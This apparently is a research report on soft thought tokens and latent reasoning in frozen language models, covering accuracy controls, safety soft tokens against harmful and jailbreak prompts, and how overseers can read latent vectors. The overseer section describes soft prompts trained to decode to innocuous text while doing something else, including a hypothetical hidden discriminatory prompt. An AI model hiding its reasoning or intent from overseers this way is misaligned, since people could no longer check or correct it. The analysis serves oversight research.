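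These results cannot show whether gains from SoftCoT depend on the content of the soft tokens, because SoftCoT did not improve this model's scores. Without soft tokens, the model scored 73.00% on MATH-500 and 85.29% on GSM8K, slightly more than the 72.87% and 84.84% it scored with them. The results are therefore more useful for judging how widely SoftCoT works than for explaining why it works.

Random vectors did raise scores in one setting, where the prompt format did not suit the model. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B does badly on questions in a chat template, because its training did not prepare it for that format. Adding random vectors at the start of the input raised its GSM8K accuracy from 37.45% to 66.07%, even though the vectors contained no information about the question, mathematics or the right format. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from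 85.75% to 76.30%.

The paper explains the effect through attention. Let L be the number of random vectors and n the number of ordinary positions. The random vectors' share of one head's attention is

w = L / (L + n e^g)

where g measures how much better the ordinary positions match the current query than the random ones do. If both match equally well, g is zero. Twenty random vectors and 100 ordinary positions then give w = 20/120, or 17%. After the model has written another 300 tokens, the share is 20/420, or 5%. The disturbance is therefore strongest for the first few words. It can push a model off a bad opening and then fade as the solution proceeds.

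This complicates any comparison with a poorly prompted model, including INTACT's comparisons with models that received only the question. Almost any change to the prompt might produce some of the gain. The tests of INTACT with altered soft tokens help estimate how much.

### Shuffled and exchanged soft tokens in INTACT

Tire and colleagues took a trained Stage 1 encoder for Llama-3.1-8B and altered its soft tokens just before the frozen model used them. They either shuffled the four blocks or replaced the soft tokens with those computed for a different question.

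| Soft tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens written | Other three sets | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For this question | 84.4 | 269 | 72.1 | 207 |
| For this question, blocks shuffled | 77.0 | 438 | 67.3 | 401 |
| From another question | 70.9 | 513 | 64.5 | 480 |
| None | 72.3 | 754 | 53.9 | 745 |

Replacing a question's soft tokens with those from another question lowers the GSM8K score by 13.5 points, more than eight standard errors. Both sets occupy the same number of positions and come from the same training, so extra positions and a general instruction about format cannot explain the loss. The soft tokens contain information about their own question, and the frozen model's answers depend on it.

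The 13.5-point gap between soft tokens from the right question and those from the wrong one may overstate how much the information helps, because the wrong soft tokens can also mislead the frozen model. The bottom row is too low a baseline, because the unaided model rarely stops generating without its chat template. With the template, it scores 78.4% on GSM8K. The right soft tokens add 6.0 points to that score and the wrong ones subtract 7.5.

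On the other three sets, even soft tokens made for a different problem raised the score by 10.6 points over using none, and they shortened the output by about a third. Information about another problem cannot have helped the model solve this one, so more than half of the 18.2-point gain on these sets must come from something that works for any question, most likely better stopping.

Shuffling the blocks lowered the GSM8K score by 7.4 points. This is weak evidence that the blocks contain a partial solution rather than a loose collection of hints, since hints should work in any order but a sequence of intermediate results might not. The evidence is weak because the encoder's training used only one order, so the drop could also come from the shuffled order being unfamiliar.

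Tire and colleagues also varied how many of the four blocks the frozen model received. Going from none to all four raised accuracy by 12.1 points on GSM8K and 18.2 on the other sets. They conclude that accuracy depends on the number of blocks, not only on whether soft tokens are present. But the output also shrank from 754 tokens to 269 as blocks were added, so the accuracy trend could instead come from the model gradually getting better at stopping.

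### One constant for every question

As a further control, Tire and colleagues replaced the encoder with 16 vectors that are the same for every question. They trained these vectors in the same way as the twelve-benchmark encoder for Llama-3.2-3B, which amounts to prompt tuning with INTACT's objectives. The table gives average accuracy after Stage 2.

| | Mathematics | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
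| Unaided | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Constant soft tokens | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| INTACT | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |
| Share of INTACT's gain that the constants achieve | 91% | 44% | 31% |

Computing soft tokens from the question added 13.1 points on common-sense problems but only 0.2 in mathematics, where solutions take the most steps. If the encoder helped mainly by working through the early steps of a problem, one would expect the larger gain in mathematics.

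Tire and colleagues object that the tie does not prove that the mathematics soft tokens contain no information about the question, because soft tokens from another question worsened performance. That result came from a larger model and a different encoder, but the two results would be compatible even without those differences. A soft token can contain an intermediate result that the frozen model would have computed anyway, in which case the right value adds little but a wrong value can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

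The science and commonsense tests are all multiple choice. On HellaSwag, where the written reasoning nearly disappears, the choice between options must happen mostly before or during the first few words. The encoder may make that choice, or it may only pass on one the frozen model has already made. Its input is the frozen model's hidden states over the question and all the options, which may already indicate the best option. Stage 2's reward for the right letter would train the encoder to find that indication and increase its effect on the answer.

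The constants also have far fewer trainable parameters than the encoder, which has 107 million. This difference in capacity could explain part of the gap in science and common sense, though even a larger module would produce the same soft tokens for every question if it ignored the question.

### The written part of the solution

Both systems do most of their reasoning in written text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SoftCoT's soft tokens do not replace the reasoning path. In their view, the model searches for a solution as it generates text, and the soft tokens only enrich the possibilities it explores.

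INTACT's training is meant to replace written steps, but the replaced part is small when measured in layers. With Llama-3.2-1B, the path to the last soft token has 88 layers, 24 in the encoder and 64 in the frozen model. The frozen model then writes about 215 tokens on GSM8K. Each token depends on the one before and takes 16 layers to compute, which adds a chain of about 3,440 layers. The encoder's 24 layers are less than 1% of the total.

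A model may write a long chain of steps without using them to reach its answer. To test this directly, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reason either in text or with five Coconut-style latent steps. They then swapped the reasoning between different questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Swapping the text reduced accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. Swapping the latent steps reduced it by at most 3.4 points, and raised it slightly on two of the models.

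The written steps clearly influenced the answers, while the latent steps hardly did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the latent steps, because the models had learned to use them on logic puzzles, and many exam questions require recall more than a chain of steps. INTACT's soft tokens had a much larger effect than the latent steps, and exchanging them lowered the score on mathematics problems by 13.5 points.

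### Causal tests of latent steps

How much answers depend on latent steps varies with the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that fine-tuned Coconut models barely need them on ProsQA. But on GSM8K, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that removing all latent steps lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut from 35.7% to 7.7%, and of one trained with CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%.

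Removing the steps also puts a model in a condition it wasn't trained on, which could cause some of the loss. One variant of Coconut was trained on the stages in partly random order, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when its latent steps were removed. Its training had probably preserved another way to solve the problems.

A finer test in the same paper copies hidden states between two runs. The model first processes one question, then a partner question with a different answer. In a third run, it processes the partner question again, but with the hidden states at selected positions copied from the first run. If D is the divergence from the first run's output, the recovery is

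1 − D(third run) / D(second run)

A recovery of 1 means the copied states fully restore the first answer, and 0 means they have no effect. On ProsQA, copying the question's positions recovered much of the answer, while copying the latent positions recovered nothing. On GSM8K, copying all the latent positions together gave the best recovery of any group for both Coconut and CODI, so these models do carry part of the solution in their latent steps when doing arithmetic.

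*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also reports that answers depend strongly on the latent steps. Removing early steps reduced accuracy, and transplanting a whole latent sequence from one problem into another shifted the answer toward the donor problem's answer more reliably than transplanting text did. This shift is better evidence that the latent steps contain a partial solution than the drop in accuracy is, because any disruption can reduce accuracy.

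Models that reason about pictures give the opposite result. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such models and found, for each, at least one uninformative replacement for the latent tokens that left accuracy roughly the same. One such replacement is enough to show that the model did not need the original content. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports only marginal changes after replacing latent tokens with noise. The only severe drop came from setting them close to zero, which made one model repeat itself.

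That drop is a reason to interpret the tests of INTACT cautiously. Shuffled blocks and soft tokens from another question can both disrupt or mislead the frozen model, so neither is an uninformative replacement. Replacing each soft token with its average over many questions would be closer to uninformative, because it removes the information about the question without adding false information.

All of these latent-reasoning models learned to produce their latent steps while learning to use them, so their results cannot show what soft tokens do for the frozen models in SoftCoT and INTACT.

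### Which weights hold the skill

An auxiliary module that cannot reason can still greatly improve a frozen model's reasoning if the frozen model already has the skill but fails to use it. Venhoff and colleagues measured how common this is, using nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and the base models they were trained from. For each pair, they built a hybrid in which the unchanged base model writes every word while the reasoning model runs alongside it.

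When the two models would choose different next words, a classifier uses the reasoning model's hidden state to identify the kind of reasoning step that is due. Each hybrid distinguishes 5 to 15 kinds. The program then adds a learned vector for that kind of step to the base model's hidden state, a little over a third of the way through its layers. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

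recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy on GSM8K was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% for the hybrid and 97.2% for the reasoning model, so the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap between the other two. Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids for the four models trained by reinforcement learning recovered an average of 76% of the gap while steering only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models, and choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20 to 28% of the gap.

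Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Recovery averaged only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's solutions, which suggests that imitation taught them new skills. The low figure could also mean that the method failed to find good vectors for those pairs.

In the hybrid, a complete reasoning model follows every word and decides when and how to intervene. Those decisions can reveal something about the solution, so the hybrid does not show that base models can reason well with a small push. SoftCoT and INTACT, by contrast, must finish their intervention before the frozen model writes anything. The division of labor still carries over to them, with one network selecting the steps and another carrying them out. This division agrees with the experiments of Petrov and colleagues, in which prefixes brought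 out skills that a model already had but did not add new ones.

### Separating the explanations that remain

Extra positions account for little of SoftCoT's gain. The soft tokens are also unlikely to carry a partial solution, because a much stronger assistant adds nothing. The gain could still come from a simple hint or a learned answer format. Format is more likely, because SoftCoT's lead is concentrated in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

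Where INTACT's reasoning is carried out depends on the subject. In mathematics, a constant instruction explains nearly all of the gain on the 3B model, and better stopping explains much of it on the 8B model. In science and common sense, the soft tokens have to contain something about the question, which could be a hint or the answer itself. Pause tokens achieved about one point of cache augmentation's 5.4-point gain on GSM8K, so extra positions are not enough to explain that gain, but the published controls do not separate the other explanations. Coda-Forno and colleagues found heavily overlapping soft tokens in a related system, which is evidence against each token holding a distinct intermediate result but does not rule it out.

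An assistant with random weights would settle much of the uncertainty about SoftCoT. Such a network knows nothing about language or arithmetic, but its hidden states still differ from one question to the next. Only the projection would learn, as usual, whereas the randomly initialized coprocessor in cache augmentation went on to train all its weights. Four versions with identical prompt wording would divide the gain into parts:

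| Source of the soft tokens | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|
| Blank tokens | – |
| Trained constants | format and style from the training data |
| Assistant with random weights | a fingerprint of the question |
| Pretrained assistant | the assistant's knowledge and ability |

The best setting for this comparison is Qwen2.5-7B on AQuA and StrategyQA, where SoftCoT gained 8 and 11 points. The gain with Llama on GSM8K is only 1.4 points, too small to divide reliably.

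INTACT requires a different experiment, because a hint and a partial solution both depend on the question. Pairs of problems that differ in a single number would distinguish the two. Suppose the frozen model receives the text of the problem in which John runs 60 miles, with the soft tokens for a version in which he runs 90. The method is the same in both, so a hint about what to add and divide would leave the answer at 10 miles per hour. Soft tokens that contain the result of the calculation would shift it toward 15. For the multiple-choice tests, a simple classifier could be trained to predict the right option from the hidden states that the encoder receives. If it did as well as INTACT, the frozen model would already have computed the answer before the encoder ran.

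## Controlling reasoning without changing the weights

A developer can use soft tokens to control a frozen model without knowing whether they carry hints or partial solutions. What matters is which parts of the model's behavior change, and how reliably. The evidence differs greatly from one part to another:

| What a developer might control | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a task | gains with SoftCoT, cache augmentation and INTACT | shown, though often small compared with good prompting |
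| Length of the output | shorter outputs from all four of INTACT's frozen models | shown as a result of training, not as an adjustable setting |
| Variety of attempts | slightly better majority votes with SoftCoT++ | plausible |
| Timing of the intervention | one system with a trained trigger | plausible |
| Refusal of harmful requests | soft tokens trained specifically for safety | shown for those tokens, untested for soft thought tokens |
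| Honesty | none | untested |

The published tests of SoftCoT and *INTACT* cover only accuracy, length and speed, so the evidence on conduct comes from other systems.

### MemGen: choosing when to intervene

SoftCoT and INTACT insert all their soft tokens before the frozen model writes its first word. In *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025), a trained component determines when to insert them instead. The frozen models in *MemGen* had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In some tasks, the model had to act as an agent, taking several actions in a row, such as searching for information or moving objects in a simulated household.

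MemGen adds two separate sets of LoRA matrices to the frozen model, one for the trigger, which determines when to intervene, and one for the weaver, which produces the soft tokens. The model generates its text with the original weights alone. The weaver takes little storage because it consists only of LoRA matrices, but running it means running the whole model with those matrices added.

Whenever the model writes a comma, a period or a similar mark, the trigger takes the hidden states so far and computes a probability of intervening:

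p_j = σ(T(h_1, …, h_{j−1}))

Here T is the trigger network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. The program then intervenes with probability p_j. If it does, the weaver turns the same hidden states into two, four or eight soft tokens, which join the context before the model continues writing. This can happen many times in one solution.

Zhang and colleagues trained the weaver first, inserting soft tokens at every punctuation mark or at a random selection of them. They then froze the weaver and trained the trigger by reinforcement learning to maximize

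R − λ Σ_j max(0, d_j − p̄)

where R is the reward for the task, d_j is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and p̄ is the average rate of intervention in the more successful attempts. Since d_j is either 0 or 1, skipping costs nothing and each intervention costs λ(1 − p̄). If the successful attempts intervened at a rate of 30%, the price is 0.7λ, and at 80% it is only 0.2λ. The trigger thus learns to intervene where the expected gain exceeds the price.

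The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The same reinforcement learning algorithm trained both systems in the middle columns, updating the model's own weights in one and the weaver in the other.

| Benchmark | Unaided | Model's weights trained | MemGen | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 58.9 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions with search) | 52.2 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 59.4 |
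| KodCode (programming) | 49.1 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 86.3 |

Over all eight benchmarks, MemGen averaged 75.9% and the model with trained weights 72.5%. INTACT's comparison with fine-tuning did not test what happens when both methods use reinforcement learning. Here both did, and the frozen model did not fall behind. However, the results include no measure of variation between training runs, and the lead on GSM8K is only about 12 problems. SoftCoT lowered the GSM8K score in these tests, whereas Xu and colleagues found a small gain with the same frozen model.

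These scores do not show how much the choice of moment contributes. For that, Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with simpler rules on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| When the weaver intervenes | GPQA (science) | KodCode | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random tokens, probability 0.2 | 15.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| At random tokens, probability 0.5 | 16.7 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| At random tokens, probability 0.8 | 12.6 | 53.6 | 62.2 |
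| At every punctuation mark | 17.3 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| When the trigger decides | 18.3 | 58.2 | 65.0 |

The trigger did best on all three tests, but it beat the rule of intervening at every punctuation mark by only 0.9 to 2.0 points. The random rules' scores suggest that chance alone could produce differences of that size. On TriviaQA, intervening with probability 0.5 scored about six points lower than with 0.2 and about five lower than with 0.8, and there is no obvious reason for the middle value to be worst. The GPQA scores are also hard to interpret because they are all below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It is therefore plausible, but not yet well supported, that the trigger has learned when to intervene.

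Zhang and colleagues also removed groups of soft tokens to find out what they do. They averaged each inserted sequence into one vector and sorted the averages into four clusters. They then ran the system on TriviaQA questions, discarding every sequence close to one chosen cluster, and annotators gave each failed attempt one of eight labels. Discarding one cluster led to more planning failures, discarding another to more faulty searches and badly formatted answers, and discarding a third to more misunderstandings of the task. Zhang and colleagues compare these roles to human planning, procedural and working memory.

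The removals show that the agent's behavior depends on the soft tokens, but they are weaker evidence that the clusters are distinct kinds of memory. Removing the cluster linked to misunderstandings also affected planning, and the study reports no comparison with removing the same number of sequences at random. The clusters may partly reflect where the soft tokens occur in a solution. In the published GSM8K examples, one cluster appears only at the start. If clusters are also tied to position on TriviaQA, removing one would disrupt a particular stage of the work and cause the errors typical of that stage, regardless of what the soft tokens contain.

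Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four subjects in turn, ending with programming. During the programming stage, the fine-tuned model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 52.3% to 24.1%, well below the 39.5% it had before any training, while MemGen's fell only from 55.7% to 53.7%. The fine-tuned model's drop is clearer evidence of catastrophic forgetting than the fine-tuned baselines in the SoftCoT experiments provide. Freezing the main model cannot fully explain MemGen's stability, because the weaver's matrices changed at every stage, which could also have caused forgetting.

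### Inserted text and steering vectors

Soft tokens are an alternative to two other ways of redirecting a frozen model. The simpler of the two is to write words into the model's reasoning, which requires no training. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes inserting a sentence at the start of the reasoning, phrased as if it were the model's own thought, and letting the model continue from there.

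With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of prompts where the model followed every formatting rule by 6.7 percentage points. In a test with irrelevant instructions planted in the data, the model ignored 46.2% of them when the prompt included a reminder. Adding the same reminder to the reasoning raised this to 66.4%, with almost no loss of quality on the main task. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the model originally refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Inserting "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised that rate by about 40 points, while compliance with the harmless requests fell by less than two.

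Insertion in the middle or at the end of the reasoning worked less well. Longer safety instructions led to more refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. Spaces and line breaks can also matter. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares two openings that use the word "Okay" with different spacing and line breaks around it. A base model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one opening and 0.2% with the other.

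The other alternative is a steering vector, which a program adds to the model's hidden state h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v represents some behavior, and α sets how strongly to push the model toward it, or away from it if α is negative. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tests such vectors on 50 new reasoning tasks. Adding them made two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect.

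An operator can change a steering vector's α from one word to the next, which SoftCoT and INTACT don't allow. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, steering toward confidence shortened responses by 8.4 to 20.0% but slightly reduced accuracy. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering helped recover the lost accuracy. INTACT also shortens outputs, but a developer who wanted a different length would have to train another encoder.

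### One soft token against text and vectors

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tried all three methods on the same frozen reasoning models, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first looked for the point at which such models stop treating a request as one to refuse. Their measure was

S_t = (1/L) Σ_l h_{l,t} · v_l

where h_{l,t} is the hidden state at layer l and position t, L is the number of layers, and v_l is a direction associated with refusal. They took these directions from ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families. While processing a harmful request, the reasoning models scored roughly like their instruction-tuned relatives. At the first generated word, usually "Okay" or "Alright", their score dropped sharply.

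Yang and colleagues therefore trained a single soft token, called SafeToken, to occupy that position. The token is the same for every request, so it needs no auxiliary module. Training it on 1,000 examples took minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on StrongReject, a safety benchmark. STAR-1, in the last row, fine-tunes the whole model.

| Intervention | 7B model | 8B model |
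|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| The word "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal vector added to the hidden states | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| SafeToken | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| STAR-1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The soft token beat both alternatives, but it was trained on worked examples of safe responses and the inserted text was not. On the 8B model, its advantage over one ordinary word was about seven of 313 requests. Position mattered more than the choice between a word and a vector. When Yang and colleagues trained the same soft token at the front of the prompt, the models gave harmful responses to 64.9% and 41.9% of requests, more than with no token. This may be partly because a constant token at the front cannot attend to the request, while one at the end can.

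SafeToken was weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On WildJailbreak, a collection of such prompts, it roughly halved the rate of harmful responses, to 24.9% on the 7B model and 23.2% on the 8B one. It also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, with the refusal rate rising from 13.2% to 37.2% on the 7B model and from 1.6% to 11.2% on Qwen3-8B, which had been fairly safe to begin with. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 53.5% to 46.0%.

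Other work on reasoning models partly supports the emphasis on the first word. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) trained a classifier on the hidden state at the first token, before any visible reasoning. The classifier predicted with about 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. They also found that existing safety interventions largely push models toward refusing too much, as SafeToken did, rather than toward deliberating more.

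However, a soft token at the start might not prevent a change late in the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a similar classifier and found that a model's intention to refuse, detected during the reasoning, dropped sharply at the final positions before the answer. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes a trained soft prompt that can be inserted into a vision-language model's output when harmful content begins to appear, so that the model reconsiders what it is writing. Like MemGen, this method intervenes partway through the output, but it does so to control the model's conduct.

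### Computing the safety tokens from the request

Unlike SafeToken, which is the same for every request, *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses an auxiliary module of the kind this report is about. A small transformer with two blocks of attention layers uses each user's request to adjust the embeddings of the system prompt, the general instructions that a developer places before the request. The frozen model then processes the adjusted embeddings and the request. Because the adjusted embeddings come first, they can change how the model processes the request, which SoftCoT's soft tokens cannot do.

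Sharma and colleagues trained the module to make a fixed refusal more likely after harmful requests and a helpful response more likely after safe ones. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, on 30 safe and 30 harmful test requests from JailbreakBench. Each cell gives the rate for safe requests, then the rate for harmful ones.

| Frozen model | Text instructions | Constant soft tokens | Sysformer | LoRA fine-tuning |
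|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 / 33 | 7 / 40 | 17 / 93 | 3 / 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 70 / 100 | 57 / 100 | 7 / 90 | 10 / 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 / 100 | 30 / 100 | 3 / 97 | 10 / 97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 / 10 | 3 / 17 | 20 / 90 | 17 / 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 / 83 | 13 / 87 | 10 / 100 | 23 / 100 |

Sysformer made Zephyr and Phi refuse far more harmful requests and made the two Llama models refuse far fewer safe ones. Each request accounts for 3.3 points, so the small differences between Sysformer and LoRA mean little, but the large changes in refusals are well beyond what chance would produce.

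The advantage over constant soft tokens is less certain than it looks, because training may hardly have changed the constant tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, they gave exactly the same refusal rates as the text they started from. Sharma and colleagues tried learning rates of at most 0.0001, while Yang and colleagues trained their constant token at 0.005, fifty times as high.

Sysformer did not protect against jailbreaks until Sharma and colleagues added six types of attack to its training data. The protection then extended only partly to 22 other types, with average refusal rates ranging from 48% on Zephyr to 73% on Mistral.

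Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, looked for a way to adjust the balance between refusing too little and too much. They compared the vector entering a layer's feed-forward part, just before the response begins, with and without a safety instruction in the prompt. If A_safe and A_clean are the two vectors and θ is the angle between them, the instruction's strength is

λ = (‖A_safe‖ / ‖A_clean‖) cos θ

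A value of 1 usually means that the instruction has little effect, since the two vectors point in nearly the same direction in practice. They then turned the instruction into soft tokens and trained them to minimize

L = −mean over harmful requests of λ² + ρ × mean over harmless requests of (1 − λ²)²

which makes the instruction strong for harmful requests and nearly inactive for harmless ones. The constant ρ sets the balance. On Gemma 3 1B, the original instruction left 13.8% of harmful requests answered and 19.6% of harmless ones refused. Values of ρ up to 5 brought the first figure below 2% but raised the second above 50%. With ρ = 10, the best soft instruction lowered both by about four points. The effect on other benchmarks was uneven, and changing ρ means training the instruction again, so an operator cannot turn this dial while the model is running.

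### What a developer needs

Training soft tokens usually requires access to the frozen model's weights, and Sharma and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because passing gradients through a larger model took too much memory. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) is a partial exception. It adjusts each prompt's embeddings while the model is in use and treats the rest of the model as a black box, so it needs no retraining or auxiliary module, but it must still be able to change the input vectors.

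A service that accepts only text does not accept such vectors, so outside developers can use soft tokens only with open models. Only the provider can use them with a closed model. Steering vectors require deeper access, to the model's hidden states. Inserting text requires the least access, but most providers of closed models do not let users write into the reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* warns that giving the public this access could make a model's safeguards easier to bypass.

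A trained module fits only one frozen model, so developers must retrain and retest it whenever the provider updates the model. Sharma and colleagues leave a module that works across models to future work. Steering vectors transfer somewhat better between models in the same family. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector derived from a base model induces backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model. Yang and colleagues took refusal directions from instruction-tuned models and used them to reduce the attack success rate on the related 8B reasoning model from 45% to 21%.

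### Evaluating the combined system

Keeping the control in a separate module has advantages for safety. A developer can number each version of the module, run the same questions with and without it, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Because the frozen model stays the same, any consistent difference between the runs must come from the module or from how the two interact. The developer can also use the module only for requests that need it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) does this with about five learned vectors, which the model receives only when it must ignore instructions planted in its data.

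Being able to remove the module is a drawback when the model depends on it for safety. Without SafeToken, the 7B model again gives harmful responses to about half of the requests in StrongReject. Every deployment has to include the token, whereas a fine-tuned model's safety training is stored in its weights.

The frozen model's earlier safety evaluation does not cover the combined system either, because it measured responses to text, and soft tokens give the model inputs that no text could produce. Testing the module by itself is not enough, because its vectors have no effect until the frozen model processes them. A module that computes its output from the request may also behave well on the test questions and differently on others. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Sysformer could create new vulnerabilities, because users' requests influence the system prompt.

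Two safety measures can interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues added SafeToken to models that other researchers' methods had already made safer. Most combinations were as safe as before or safer. But the 8B model fine-tuned with SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a safety phrase, gave harmful responses to 0.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts without SafeToken and 11.3% with it. An evaluator who had tested the fine-tuned model and seen SafeToken make the original model safer would have had no reason to expect this increase.

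## What an overseer can read

An evaluator can compare outputs to find out that a module changes a model's behavior, but not what the module passed on. When a model reasons in text, an overseer (a person or program that checks the model's work) can read every step it writes. With SoftCoT or INTACT, the overseer can still read the question and the frozen model's text, but the 4 to 16 vectors between them don't correspond to words.

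### Looking up the nearest words

The simplest way to read a soft token v is to look up the word whose embedding e(w) is closest to it, usually the one with the largest dot product v · e(w). Lester and colleagues inspected their learned prompts with a similar lookup.

The lookup discards most of what a vector contains. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every vector whose first number is larger than its second decodes to the first word, so a reader sees the same word for (3, 2) and (1, −40), even though a model could respond to them very differently.

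Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, used this gap to disguise soft prompts. They trained constant soft tokens for a frozen GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using the loss

ℓ(p) + γ ‖p − e(target text)‖² / L

where ℓ(p) is the ordinary loss on a classification task, L is the number of soft tokens, and the second term pulls them toward the embeddings of an unrelated text. One prompt sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment, yet it decoded word for word to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5%, and undisguised prompts averaged 50.3%. Over 62 target texts and five tasks, disguise cost at most 2.3% of the accuracy on average. On four of the tasks, the decoded text overlapped with the target by at least 94%.

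Khashabi and colleagues trained these prompts to mislead. Their experiment shows that a sensible decoding is no evidence of what a soft token does, but not that ordinary soft tokens decode to nonsense. They warn that a vendor could sell a soft prompt for ranking résumés that discriminates against a minority and reassure customers by showing them its harmless decoding. Disguising the prompts reduced accuracy less on larger GPT-2 models. The disguise largely failed with four soft tokens, the number SoftCoT usually uses, but worked with seven or more. INTACT uses 16. These thresholds come from constant prompts on models released in 2019 and may not hold for newer systems.

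### Decoders trained with the latent steps

A developer who wants readable vectors can train for them. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added a second language model to the training of Coconut and CODI. This decoder receives one latent vector z_k and has to write the k-th step of the worked solution, y_k:

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p_dec(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,<t})

The decoder never receives the question, so it has to get a step's particular numbers from z_k. The gradient passes through the decoder into the latent vectors and the main model. With GPT-2, training with the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8%, but CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%. When Wei and colleagues used five latent vectors without the decoder, Coconut's accuracy fell to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and had lost most information about arithmetic operators. The finished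 system does not need the decoder to answer questions, but an overseer could keep it to read the latent vectors.

*LaDiR* (2025) describes vectors that come from text. An encoder compresses each sentence of a written solution into a block of vectors, and a frozen language model has to reconstruct the sentence from the block. A reasoning model then learns to generate these blocks for new questions and answer from them.

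Both methods train the model that does the reasoning, whereas *INTACT* keeps it frozen and trains each block of soft tokens only to have the same effect as a written step. Tire and colleagues don't claim that the blocks can be read, and they list this as a limitation. A developer could probably add SIM-CoT's loss to INTACT's encoder, because each block already stands for one step. A decoder could then recover the step from the block, but the frozen model might still respond to something else in the same vectors.

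An overseer can read some latent steps without a special decoder. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* multiplies the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI models by the output matrix and keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. Together with the numbers in the question, these tokens contained a complete correct solution for 65 to 93% of the GSM8K problems that a model solved correctly, depending on the model. When the same check used five solutions to other problems, at least one of them appeared in only 2 to 8% of cases.

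An overseer usually does not have the correct solution to search for, so the same study guesses a step from the decoded numbers, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as that step implies. For a GPT-2 Coconut model, this method found a full chain of steps behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate was much lower, by up to 62 percentage points, for wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

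These models also learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent steps resemble written ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports that a linear map can reconstruct written steps from latent vectors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A soft token from an auxiliary module is harder to read with the output matrix, because the token enters at the model's input and the matrix works on last-layer hidden states. A researcher would have to decode the frozen model's hidden states at the soft tokens' positions instead.

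### Models that describe hidden states in words

Another option is to train a language model to put hidden states into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One writes a description z of a hidden state h, and the other has to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of

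‖h − R(z)‖²

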